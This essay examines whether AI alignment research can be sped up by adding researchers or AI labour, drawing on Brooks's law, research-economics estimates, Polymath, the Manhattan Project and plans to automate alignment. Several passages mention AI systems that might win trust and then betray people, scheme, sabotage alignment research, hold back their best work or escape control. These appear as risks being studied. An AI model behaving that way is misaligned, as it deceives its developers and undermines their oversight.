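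Peer review also needs people to agree on what counts as a good result. Mathematicians have such a standard, but in 2019 Christiano told Wiblin and Harris that alignment was still far from having a mature method that everyone expected to make progress. He did see the field moving that way. Different groups at OpenAI had begun running similar experiments, and their thinking had moved closer to that of long-term safety researchers at DeepMind, another AI company. This is more encouraging than Soares's account three years later, in which leading researchers each followed a separate approach. Researchers may agree more easily about experiments than about theories.

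Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, jimrandomh, argued that friendly AI should gain more from growth than the chip industry, because a field with little money still has easy gains to make from spending. Yudkowsky replied that the difference in serial depth would matter even if chips kept improving at the same rate.

In Soares's model, both views can be right at different times, because a small field gains enormously from money until it has 40 researchers, so the argument was strongest in 2013. By 2018, Christiano thought the number of safety researchers had grown significantly, perhaps doubling as a share of the AI field, but he still thought it would be very cheap to add another 10% to the technical research done in advance.

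Yudkowsky had another reason to think economic growth harmful, which doesn't depend on serial research. The movement of people concerned about AI was growing faster than the economy, so delay would give it time to get larger. Owencb called this the strongest single argument against economic growth, but pointed out that faster economic growth might also make the movement grow faster.

Suppose the movement doubles every five years and AGI is 40 years away. If economic growth makes AI research 25% faster, AGI will arrive in 32 years instead.

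| Effect of growth on the movement | Size when AGI arrives, compared with today |
|---|---|
| No extra growth, AGI in 40 years | 256 times |
| AGI in 32 years, movement grows no faster | 84 times |
| AGI in 32 years, movement grows 12.5% faster | 147 times |
| AGI in 32 years, movement grows 25% faster | 256 times |

Owencb expected the true effect to be between the second and fourth rows, but was less sure about the upper limit than the lower one. If the movement spreads mainly through events in AI, faster AI progress might even make the movement larger by the time AGI arrives.

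A third commenter, Vaniver, suspected that people see their own work as more serial than it is and other people's as easier to divide. He suggested asking researchers whether they would rather have two copies of themselves working for six months, followed by six months of nothing, or one copy working for a year. The more serial their work is, the more they should prefer the single copy. If AI researchers also preferred the single copy, that would weaken the claim that alignment is unusually serial.

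### Research that has to wait for capable models

The replies so far are about doing the same work faster. Another reply is that much alignment work consists of experiments on AI systems, and researchers cannot run the most useful ones until those systems are capable enough.

Christiano described such experiments to Wiblin and Harris. His team at OpenAI was working on two methods for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In debate, AI systems argue and a person judges who is right. In amplification, a person uses several copies of the current AI as assistants while training the next version. Testing either method properly requires models that can follow and produce arguments. Much of the team's work over the previous year had therefore gone into using larger language models and building tools to run experiments on them.

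He divided the remaining uncertainties into three groups, and he thought that experiments could help a great deal with two of them. The third was the conceptual question of how to find an approach that would keep working as AI systems became more capable, so even the empirical view left some theoretical work to do.

More powerful systems would also provide evidence about how hard alignment is. In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano said he wanted to know whether an AI would behave well to gain people's trust and then betray them, despite modest efforts to prevent this. He also wanted to see how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and whether they learn things that simple supervision misses. He expected any failures of the obvious methods to show which parts of the problem were hard.

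In 2022, Soares criticised people who justified doing capabilities research by arguing that alignment would become easier once AGI was near. He said some people at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's research laboratory FAIR thought this way. He later explained that he had included Anthropic because many people there seemed to believe that alignment work had to wait for an AGI to study, but he credited it with trying at the time not to advance the public state of capabilities. A reader replied that people at Anthropic probably held the weaker view that some questions can be studied only with models above a certain level of ability.

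Even if the weaker view is right, capabilities research helps experimenters only if it brings useful models forward by more than it brings AGI forward. Suppose useful models are eight years away and AGI is 12 years away, which leaves four years for experiments. Research that brings both forward by two years still leaves four years for experiments, but theorists have two years less. If research instead makes useful models available in six years and AGI in 11, experimenters have five years, but theorists still have one year less.

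One reader of Soares's note thought the most important quantity was a similar interval, the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and having an AI far more capable than people. He guessed that each doubling of this interval might be worth between 0.5% and 1% of the value of the future. Keeping existing systems close to the best that current technology allows might lengthen it, because progress would then contain fewer sudden jumps. Another reader asked why safety-minded capabilities researchers would lengthen the interval instead of bringing both ends forward. A third expected the interval to be negative, because developers might build a superintelligence without understanding how it worked, for example by trying huge numbers of designs and keeping the most successful. In that case, researchers would not understand what they were building in time to prepare for it.

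### Many researcher-years in a few calendar years

Soares presented the disagreement as an invented conversation with a conscientious capabilities researcher, based on arguments he had heard. The researcher says that alignment is hard partly because nobody has an artificial mind to study, and that capabilities research will supply one. The researcher is also willing to stop once AGI is close.

Soares doubts there will be much time left by then. Several groups are likely to make the same discoveries at about the same time. AI researchers tend to publish their ideas, companies are bad at keeping secrets from hackers, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is safe to continue.

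The researcher accepts that there may be few calendar years left but expects many more researcher-years. The best scientists will want to work on alignment when they can study a real misaligned AI. The danger will be more obvious, and there will be more money for solving it.

A late influx of people could add researcher-years quickly. Five hundred people working for 20 years supply 10,000 researcher-years, while 5,000 people working for the last four years supply 20,000. But in Soares's model, four years are less than a sixth of a 25-year chunk, however many people join. He thinks the world will respond less sensibly than the researcher hopes. Even if it responded that well, he would expect the effort to fail, because a field cannot replace its basic concepts three times in about five years.

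His own numbers allow a compromise, however, because only four people have to work on the long chunks. If they start early enough, thousands of others can do the remaining 900 researcher-years shortly before AGI, when the models are better and more people want to help. On this view, work close to AGI is extremely valuable as long as somebody has already done the long chunks. The two approaches conflict mainly when capabilities research shortens the time available to those four people.

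### Methods that only have to work for the next model

The reader of Soares's note who thought a practical craft of alignment might be good enough for some systems also suggested how that craft could keep up with later ones. Researchers could use models they had already aligned to help develop methods for aligning the next models before anyone built them. He called this "alignment escape velocity". The methods would have to stay ahead of the models at every stage, which he thought would probably require an agreement not to build systems more capable than people know how to align.

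He also expected slow progress, with at least a few years between an AI as capable as an unintelligent person and one as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. Slow progress gives researchers more chances to test a method before they depend on it.

Christiano's amplification similarly has each AI help people supervise the next. As the systems improve, people do less of the supervision themselves, so any fault in an early system could affect its successors. If each new generation has a 95% chance of staying aligned, the chance that ten generations all do is about 60%, and at 99% each it is about 90%. The odds are better if people can find and correct mistakes between generations, which is one reason Christiano cares so much about staying able to change course.

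Soares doubts that progress will allow this. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Experience with earlier models would then be a poor guide to the next one. One reader disagreed. He thought a sudden jump might happen once but would rarely account for all of an AI's progress, and that the rest would be slower and smoother. He also thought people reason badly about new subjects without testing their ideas, so theory alone would probably go wrong.

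Christiano and MIRI disagree partly because they have different standards of success. According to AI Impacts, Christiano thinks MIRI wants a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. He would settle for leaving the next generation of intelligent systems in at least as good a position as people were in when they built them, and letting those systems deal with what comes after. His goal requires less theory in advance.

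The main question is whether alignment still lacks a theory or mainly lacks tested techniques. If it lacks a theory, a few people may need decades to find one, and extra money and better models will help only a little. Thousands of people could work at once if the need is for techniques, testing them on models that did not exist in 2013. Neither side holds purely one view. Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers could solve the problem on paper in advance, and Soares was pessimistic enough about abstract theory that he did not want everyone working on it. But Christiano was not convinced that there was a deep central difficulty, whereas MIRI thought there was one and that his methods only hid it. If that difficulty exists, methods that work on one generation of models should keep failing on the next, in ways that further testing does not fix.

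## What the history of research says about adding people

Soares argued from Einstein and Grothendieck, and his critics argued from wartime engineering, but neither side counted cases. Other researchers have measured what happens when teams, fields and economies gain people. Most find that extra people help, but less than proportionally. Their results are much weaker evidence about the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order in a piece of research.

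### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from people who would otherwise be working on it, and there are more people to keep informed.

In one of Brooks's examples, three programmers expect to finish a job in four months, but the work planned for the first month takes two. Nine person-months of work remain, so without help they will finish at the end of month five. Their manager adds two people. One of the three spends month three training them, which leaves seven person-months of work for five people. That would take another 1.4 months, so they would still finish before the end of month five. But somebody also has to divide three people's work among five, and having more parts means more testing of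 how they work together. If this adds more than three person-months, the project finishes later than it would have without the new people. Brooks expected a manager who added six people to do even worse (quoted in Effectiviology's *Brooks’ Law*).

The effort of coordination can also grow faster than the team. According to *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a glossary of programmers' slang, the gain from dividing work among N programmers is proportional to N, while the effort of coordinating them is proportional to N². Suppose each programmer spends 1% of their working time coordinating with each colleague. Ten programmers then do the work of 9.1, fifty do the work of 25.5, and a hundred do the work of one. Real organisations avoid most of this overhead by not making everyone talk to everyone, and Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*.

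Brooks's broader conclusion is close to the bound T ≥ max(D, W/N). Paul M. Jones (2010) quotes him in *the miserable mathematics of the man month* as saying that the number of months a project takes depends on its "sequential constraints", and that the largest useful number of people depends on how many independent subtasks it has. A manager can therefore plan to use fewer people over more months, but can't plan to finish sooner by adding people.

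GitHub, a website that stores code and its history of changes, has since let researchers study many projects at once. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) began with more than 125 million code collections. They removed copies, inactive projects and single-developer projects, then sampled 201 of the rest to cover team sizes from 2 to 1,711. For each 42-week period, they compared team size with how much code each member changed. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling the team reduced the average member's output by 22–30%.

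A team twice as large whose members each produce 70–78% as much still produces 40–56% more in total. The result supports diminishing returns, but not the claim that extra people make a project finish later. Gote and colleagues compared existing teams, so they did not test what happens when a manager adds people to a late project.

Other studies of open-source software disagree even about whether returns diminish. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that output can grow faster than the team. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes work by Murić and colleagues, who found the same in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, though the effect weakened once a team had more than ten. Gote and colleagues think such disagreements probably come from how researchers select projects and measure output. In *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), Hoess, Paradis and colleagues repeated three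 influential software studies with four data extraction tools, and the choice of tool changed the conclusion of one study.

### The exponent λ

Economists ask the same question about all the research in a country. Many of them use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because 4^0.5 = 2. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, an effect they call "stepping on toes", for example when several companies race for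 the same patent.

| λ | Pace with 4 times the researchers | Pace with 100 times the researchers | Researchers needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 times | 1.6 times | 1,024 times |
| 0.2 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 4 times |
| 0.85 | 3.2 times | 50 times | 2.3 times |

Published estimates cover this whole range. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier results between 0.10 and 0.85. Abdih and Joutz found 0.21, while Porter and Stern found values from 0.20 to 0.85, depending on the method. The GitHub figures, written in the same form, give an exponent between about 0.49 and 0.64.

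One reason for the wide range is that technology has no natural unit, so several of these studies count patents instead. Another is that steady growth reveals very little about λ. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n and technology at a constant rate g, Jones's equation requires

g = λn/(1 − φ).

With n at 4% a year, technology also grows at 4% a year if λ = 1 and φ = 0, or if both are 0.5. Both pairs fit the same history, but a sudden fourfold increase in researchers would make progress four times as fast if λ is 1 and only twice as fast if λ is 0.5. People who hope for a late rush of alignment researchers need to know the effect of such a sudden increase, but the historical data rarely contain one.

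An estimate for a whole economy may also overstate how much extra researchers would speed up work on a single problem. When a country gains researchers, many of them start work on new products and questions, whereas newcomers to one problem have to find something useful to do on it. The equation also sets no upper limit on speed. With λ at 0.5, it implies that 625 times as many researchers would do 25 years of work in one year, but Soares's long chunks would still take 25 years. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, rejects the idea that speed has no limit.

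### After a leading scientist dies

Soares thinks that a field often has to wait for a new generation to replace its founders' concepts. The physicist Max Planck similarly remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and younger people grow up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 small subfields where these scientists had worked to 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

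After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Everyone else published 8.6% more. Total output rose by about 5.2%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The newcomers' work was unusually influential. The number of their papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number of rarely cited papers hardly changed. Most of these researchers came from other fields, worked on the subfield's central questions, drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and seldom built on the dead scientist's work. Their total output did not rise, because they moved effort away from other subjects.

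This supports Soares's view that prominent researchers can keep a field on a particular course, but it gives much less support to a delay of decades. Within five years, the newcomers' extra papers had fully made up for the co-authors' decline, and nobody had to wait for a new generation of students, because the newcomers were already working elsewhere. A field could still wait a long time for its leader to go, since the scientists in the study died an average of about 33 years after finishing their degrees. But Azoulay and colleagues did not measure how much faster the field would have advanced without these scientists, and they say most of their evidence concerns the direction of research rather than its rate.

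The study also covers ordinary progress within a settled framework. Soares has in mind replacing the framework, which may be different, although Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier tests found little support for the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do. If newcomers stay away because challenging a leader looks unpromising, funders might attract them sooner by paying for approaches the leader does not share.

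### Small teams and original work

Adding people might also change the kind of research that gets done. Wu, Wang and Evans studied more than 50 million papers, patents and software products in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017). The final version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covered more than 65 million.

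They used a disruption index, which measures whether later work cites a paper instead of its sources or together with them:

D = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.4. A score near 1 suggests that the paper replaced what came before, and a score near −1 suggests that it built on earlier work.

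Average disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Single authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but their papers were 72% more likely to be in the top 5% by disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and accounted for subject matter. This fits the view that new concepts come from a few people thinking for a long time.

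In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie argued that the finding comes largely from the index. Larger teams cite more references, and each extra reference gives later authors another chance to cite the paper together with one of its sources, which raises B. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until papers from teams of every size had similar numbers, disruption rose with team size. It also rose on their new measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results.

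Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), which showed that the new measure tends to label almost everything important as disruptive. Suppose 100 later papers cite a discovery, and 20 of them also cite a minor source that nobody else cites. The discovery scores (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6 against this source, although every paper that cites the source also cites the discovery. A long list of minor sources can therefore hide a paper's dependence on one major predecessor. The new measure classed 106 of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers as disruptive, although the original index had classed all 107 as developing earlier work.

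The two groups disagree even about whether the original index falls as reference lists get longer. Huang and Xie find that it falls steeply up to about 30 references, while Lin and colleagues find no consistent trend among papers with the same number of authors. Lin and colleagues also report that larger teams remain more likely to produce strongly developmental work when the number of references is the same. Until someone explains why their results differ, the finding that small teams are more original is weak support for either side of the argument about alignment. Small teams also do not require a small field, since a funder with money for a thousand researchers could support 500 pairs.

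### Mathematics by many people and by one

In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that large numbers of people work on hard problems together in blog comments. In the first Polymath project, a couple of dozen contributors looked for a simpler proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about unavoidable lines in a many-dimensional game of noughts and crosses. They found one for the main case in about six weeks. Much of the theory already existed, since Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved the theorem in 1991, and Gowers began the project with a possible strategy.

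In 2010, participants in a later Polymath project tried to solve the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about whether any sequence of +1s and −1s can stay balanced along all its regularly spaced terms. They reduced it to a more manageable problem but could not finish because part of the theory was missing. Terence Tao solved it in 2015, using their reduction and new methods that grew out of work Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł published that year. More participants in 2010 might have found those methods sooner, but until someone did, dividing up the remaining work would not have helped.

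Yitang Zhang, working largely alone, proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than 70 million. He worked on the problem for about three years before he saw how to solve it, then needed several more months to write the proof. He built on a method that Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had developed in 2005 and that had brought them close to the result.

Once Zhang's proof was public, another Polymath group reduced the 70 million to 4,680 within a few months. James Maynard, working alone, then reached 600 with a different approach, and Tao independently found a similar one at about the same time. The group combined the methods and reached 246 in 2014. Many people working together could improve an existing argument very quickly, but the larger changes of method came from individuals. Tao and Maynard's near-simultaneous discovery suggests that adding people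 also makes it more likely that someone will take the next step soon after it becomes possible.

### The first atomic bombs

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, took about three years, from the summer of 1942 to the first test in July 1945. At its height it employed well over 100,000 people. The basic theory existed before the project began. Physicists had understood since early 1939 that a uranium nucleus could split and release energy, and they soon realised that this might produce a chain reaction.

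The Manhattan Project had enough money to do several things at once that a cheaper programme would have done in turn. It funded several methods of separating uranium isotopes before anyone knew which would work best. It also started building the large plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, before a smaller reactor in Tennessee had produced enough plutonium for the project's chemists and physicists to study properly.

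But nobody could examine plutonium from a reactor until a reactor had made some. The designers planned a bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another, like a gun. When samples from the Tennessee reactor arrived in the spring of 1944, measurements showed that too many of their atoms split on their own, so the bomb would blow itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. Earlier samples, made in tiny amounts with particle accelerators, had not revealed the problem. The laboratory abandoned the design in July 1944 and moved most of its effort to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides.

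The implosion design was ready for testing a year later, partly because a small group had been studying it since 1943. Funding a second approach could not make the decisive measurement possible earlier, but it greatly reduced the time lost afterwards. Alignment researchers who expect to learn important things only from more capable models could likewise prepare several approaches before those models exist.

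### A young field with unknown steps

The record gives fairly good reason to expect that more people would speed up much of alignment research. If λ is between 0.10 and 0.85, a field with ten times as many researchers would advance about 1.3 to 7 times as fast. At a λ of 0.5, work that would otherwise take 25 years would take about eight. That estimate treats alignment as average research, and nobody has measured λ for alignment itself. That would require an agreed measure of progress, which the field lacks.

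The cases also suggest that extra people help most when people already know what kind of work they have to do, as they did when improving Zhang's bound and building the Manhattan Project's plants. Extra people helped less when the next step needed a method or a material that did not exist yet. Soares and his critics disagree about whether alignment still lacks a theory it needs, so the success of earlier crash programmes cannot settle their argument.

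The historical record is also biased toward chains of steps that somebody completed. Historians can trace the steps that led to general relativity because Einstein finished it, and each step looks necessary in hindsight. They can't rerun the years before 1915 with a hundred more physicists to see whether somebody would have found a shorter route. The mathematicians who stopped work on the Erdős problem would have had little basis for predicting that the missing ideas would arrive in five years rather than fifty. Alignment researchers can't yet list their remaining steps either, and past research includes examples consistent with times both much shorter and much longer than Soares's 25 years.

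## The argument that AI researchers can supply the missing time

The Manhattan Project could hire more physicists, but it couldn't make them think faster. A project with capable AI researchers could run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, and each copy might also get through a line of thought faster than a person. Some people who expect alignment to take a lot of work therefore hope to fit much of it into the last months or years before superintelligence.

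*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems could enlarge the research workforce by becoming better and faster at AI research. Extra copies, like extra staff, increase N in the bound T ≥ max(D, W/N), but only faster thinking shortens D, the time needed for a chain of dependent steps. A million copies working at human speed would still need 25 years for one of Soares's long chunks.

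### Faster thinking and the steps that stay slow

If AI researchers get through a chain of dependent steps s times as fast as people, a chain that would take people D years takes the AI researchers D/s years. At 15 times human speed, 25 years of such work takes 20 months.

This assumes that AI speeds up every step. Some steps may keep their old pace, for example because an experiment has to run for a fixed time. If these steps make up a fraction f of the chain, the time becomes

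T = D[f + (1 − f)/s].

If a fifth of the 25-year chain can't be sped up, that part still takes five years. The other 20 years of work take 16 months at 15 times human speed, so the whole chain takes about 6.3 years.

| Part of the chain that stays slow | 5 times human speed | 15 times | 100 times | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 20 months | 3 months | No time |
| 5% | 6 years | 2.8 years | 1.5 years | 1.25 years |
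| 20% | 9 years | 6.3 years | 5.2 years | 5 years |

If a fifth of the chain stays slow, doing the rest of the work 100 times faster instead of 15 times faster saves just over a year. Halving the slow part would save 2.3 years, even if the AI got no faster.

Computer engineers know this relation as Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied it to science as a whole. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole gets done only about 65% faster. He called the analysis simplistic because it assumes the bottlenecks keep their proportions. Researchers who could think very fast might, for instance, redesign an experiment to take less time.

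A large supply of chips does not guarantee fast thinking either. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems need more sequential computation, which extra parallel computation cannot replace. It criticises the AI field for reporting computing power as a single number, as if the two kinds were interchangeable. A project's chip count is therefore only a rough guide to how many AI researchers it can run, and a much worse guide to how fast each one can think.

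### Leike's minimal system and OpenAI's four-year plan

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, published an influential version of the idea in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He reasoned that people can solve only a small part of all possible problems, and that a permanent solution to alignment may not be among them. He proposed a more modest goal, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He called this a minimal viable product (MVP), a business term for the simplest useful version of a product.

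In the forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter considered getting good alignment research out of early AI systems about as important as having people do the research themselves. The commenter added that the two overlap, since doing a lot of alignment research is a good way to learn how to automate it.

OpenAI adopted the approach in July 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains that a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher at about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of its computing power.

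Leike told 80,000 Hours that he was optimistic partly because judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. He also thought that aligning the next generation of models was much easier than aligning a superintelligence.

If alignment does contain a 25-year chain, AI researchers would have had to be very fast to meet the deadline. Suppose building the AI researcher took three of the four years, and people advanced the chain at their normal pace in the meantime. That would leave 22 years of serial work for the fourth year, so the AI would have to work at least 22 times as fast as people.

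OpenAI never completed the plan. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, so it is unknown whether the team's approach would have worked. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works on automated alignment researchers, according to Longterm Wiki.

### Carlsmith's case for automating the research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed Leike's idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He fears a feedback loop in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems. If safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few, he expects them to run out of time unless the problem needs little work or developers slow down considerably.

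By an "alignment MVP", Carlsmith means AI labour that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He compares building one with the "humans-only path", on which people work out how to align a superintelligence without such help. His argument for starting with the MVP has three parts:

- building an MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could do the harder task could also build an MVP;
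- people might manage to build an MVP even if aligning a superintelligence directly is beyond them;
- even if people could do both, the MVP would probably save time, because much of the remaining research would go to faster workers that are easier to multiply.

He points out that hardly anyone expects humans to build a superintelligence directly either. Most people expect AI to gradually take over capabilities research and finish the work.

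The claim that an MVP is no harder to build is difficult to dispute. How much easier it is matters more. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier, but accepts that people can disagree. In terms of time, the question is how much of the longest chain comes before anyone can build a trustworthy AI researcher. If that part takes D₁ years and the rest would take people D₂ years, then

T = D₁ + D₂/s.

If 5 years of a 25-year chain come before the MVP and 20 come after it, the total is again about 6.3 years when AI does the later work at 15 times human speed. If 20 years come before it and 5 after, the total is about 20.3 years. Someone who agrees with Soares that the field lacks the right concepts for thinking about minds could argue that researchers need those concepts before they can trust an AI to do alignment research, in which case most of the chain would stay at human speed.

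Carlsmith's answer is to automate the research in stages. He expects AI to take over experimental alignment research first, because people are fairly good at judging experiments. Huge numbers of AI researchers could then improve the methods for studying and supervising AI systems. Better methods would help people automate conceptual research, which is harder to check. This plan needs some trustworthy AI labour early on, but not a finished theory of minds before the first stage.

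Carlsmith also distinguishes reaching an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer do anything meaningful to keep the research safe or good. Before hand-off, AI researchers could keep working while people read the results and stepped in only when they found a problem. Human reading speed would then slow the research only some of the time.

He also argues that at least one developer would probably have sufficiently capable AI researchers for some time before losing control of them, because an AI able to escape human control would probably also be able to do alignment research at the level of the best people. But this doesn't establish how long the opportunity would last. At 15 times human speed, six months would provide only seven and a half years of serial work.

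Carlsmith admits that he has no clever solution if a project reaches an alignment MVP but has too little time or computing power to finish. A project might also fail before reaching an alignment MVP. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of good work for training AI researchers and few experts to judge their work. The AI systems might also scheme, meaning that they deliberately pursue power against their developers' wishes, and sabotage the research or hold back their best work. Carlsmith therefore still wants developers to be ready to slow down.

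If no amount of expert-level AI research is enough, he suggests either never building superintelligence or finding ways to enhance human researchers. One possibility is whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Such a copy might keep the person's values but think faster, so it too could reduce the time needed for a chain of dependent steps.

### What a month of lead buys

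In 2023, Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much alignment research a project could do during a pause. In his example, a cautious group stays ahead of its competitors until its next advance would create a significant risk of AI taking control. It then stops advancing its AI and uses all its chips for alignment research until the others catch up.

The calculation begins with a model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. With standard assumptions about training, the model would have about 11 trillion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The group then runs as many copies of it as it can on the same chips:

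- Together the chips produce about 20 million tokens a second. Finnveden's notes use the more exact figure of 23 million.
- Each copy writes 50 tokens a second in a single stream.
- One second of a human researcher's work takes 100 tokens, divided equally among ten streams running at the same time.

Each stream has to write ten tokens to match one second of human work, which takes a fifth of a second, so the AI researcher works five times as fast as a person. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, which makes it 15 times as fast overall. Finnveden concluded that each month of lead was worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months.

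Finnveden's inputs actually give about 46,000 researchers. One AI researcher uses ten streams of 50 tokens a second, or 500 tokens a second, and 23 million tokens a second divided by 500 is 46,000. He seems to have divided by an extra factor of three. The chips do as much work each second as 230,000 people at their desks, and he divided this by 15 to get the number of AI researchers. He should have divided by five, because the 15 includes a factor of three for the longer working day, which affects how much each researcher does in a month and not how many can run at once.

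With the correction, a month of lead provides 57,500 researcher-years, far more than the 1,000 in Soares's whole model. But serial work still runs at 15 times human speed, so a 25-year chunk of it needs 20 months of lead. The six-month pause that Scher and colleagues thought the United States could spare would cover less than a third of those 20 months.

Finnveden said that he had more or less made up the 100 tokens. He also assumed the ten streams, and took the 50 tokens a second from a guess in another forum post. The assumption about streams matters most for serial time, because it turns parallel computation into faster research. If one second of a researcher's thinking can't be split into ten parts that run at once, the same chips support more researchers, but each one works much more slowly.

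FormaTheoria, the project that translated mathematics into Lean, provides measured figures as an alternative. Its agents were 4.2 times as fast when they worked in parallel, and they used 45.7% more tokens. The table's last row applies those figures to a researcher who would otherwise need 100 tokens in one stream.

| Tokens for one second of human research | Speed compared with a person | AI researchers | Time for a 25-year chain |
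|---|---|---|---|
| 100, in ten streams (Finnveden) | 15 times | 46,000 | 20 months |
| 100, in one stream | 1.5 times | 460,000 | 16.7 years |
| 1,000, in ten streams | 1.5 times | 46,000 | 16.7 years |
| 146, divided as well as in FormaTheoria | 6.3 times | 75,000 | 4 years |

Even the last row may be too optimistic for conceptual work, because the agents in FormaTheoria had a published proof to follow.

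The number of chips is badly out of date because companies have bought so many since early 2023. But more chips mainly add researchers rather than speed them up. Finnveden considered a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation in four months instead of a year, and found that the group could run about 100 times as many copies. That would be 4.6 million researchers after the correction, but he still had them working at 15 times human speed. To shorten the chain, a project needs models that write faster or use fewer tokens per step.

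Finnveden also listed practical problems. Thieves could copy the model and end the lead at once. The group might not be able to afford a long pause, because training is expensive and selling access to a model tends to reveal how it works. AI researchers will have different strengths from people, so they may do some research tasks very efficiently and others badly. How much work they can safely do may depend on how much alignment research people have already done.

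The lead may be shorter than it looks, because competitors may have similar AI systems to speed them up once they reach the leader's present level. Suppose competitors are six months behind at today's pace, but these systems would make them three times as fast over that stretch. They would then catch up in two months, which would allow only 30 months of serial work at Finnveden's speed.

Finnveden did not regard the estimate as a reason to rely on automation. He expected AI to become useful for alignment and capabilities research at about the same time. He thought that once AI could speed up alignment work more than threefold, superintelligence would be only months or years away. He considered it much safer for developers to slow down together and use AI researchers during the extra time.

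### Trammell's limit on useful researchers

Having 46,000 AI researchers is useful only if there is enough different work for them to do. Trammell, who heads the economics team at the research organisation Epoch AI, built his July 2026 model around this problem. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams doing the same research make only one set of discoveries.

He limits effective research input to whichever is scarcer, the raw input or the amount that existing methods can put to use. In symbols,

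E = min(R, P),

where R is the raw research input, such as the number of AI researchers adjusted for their ability, and P is the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb. Parallelization technology is Trammell's name for the tools and methods that let more research effort be used productively at once. If R is 46,000 and P is 5,000, the other 41,000 researchers add nothing until the methods improve.

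Trammell illustrates the limit with a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once and so raise P. He also cites Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents, which lets a single project use more computing power productively.

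Models of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research by AI gets faster and faster, usually set no upper limit on the speed of research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found evidence that feedback between better AI and faster research could overcome diminishing returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes diminishing returns to parallel labour in its model. Trammell objects that diminishing returns alone, as in Jones's equation, set no upper limit on speed.

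*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* raises similar doubts. The debate often depends on a number r, which measures how strongly software improves in response to extra research. If r is above 1, AI that improves its own software could keep accelerating on the same chips, while if r is below 1, it would slow down. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1. They come from a period with far fewer researchers than automation would supply, so they give little information about shortages of computing power or limits on parallel work at that larger scale.

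Trammell describes three cases for what happens once AI does all the research:

- P grows at least as fast as R, so the usual models remain correct;
- P grows more slowly than R but faster than technology, so progress still accelerates, but less quickly;
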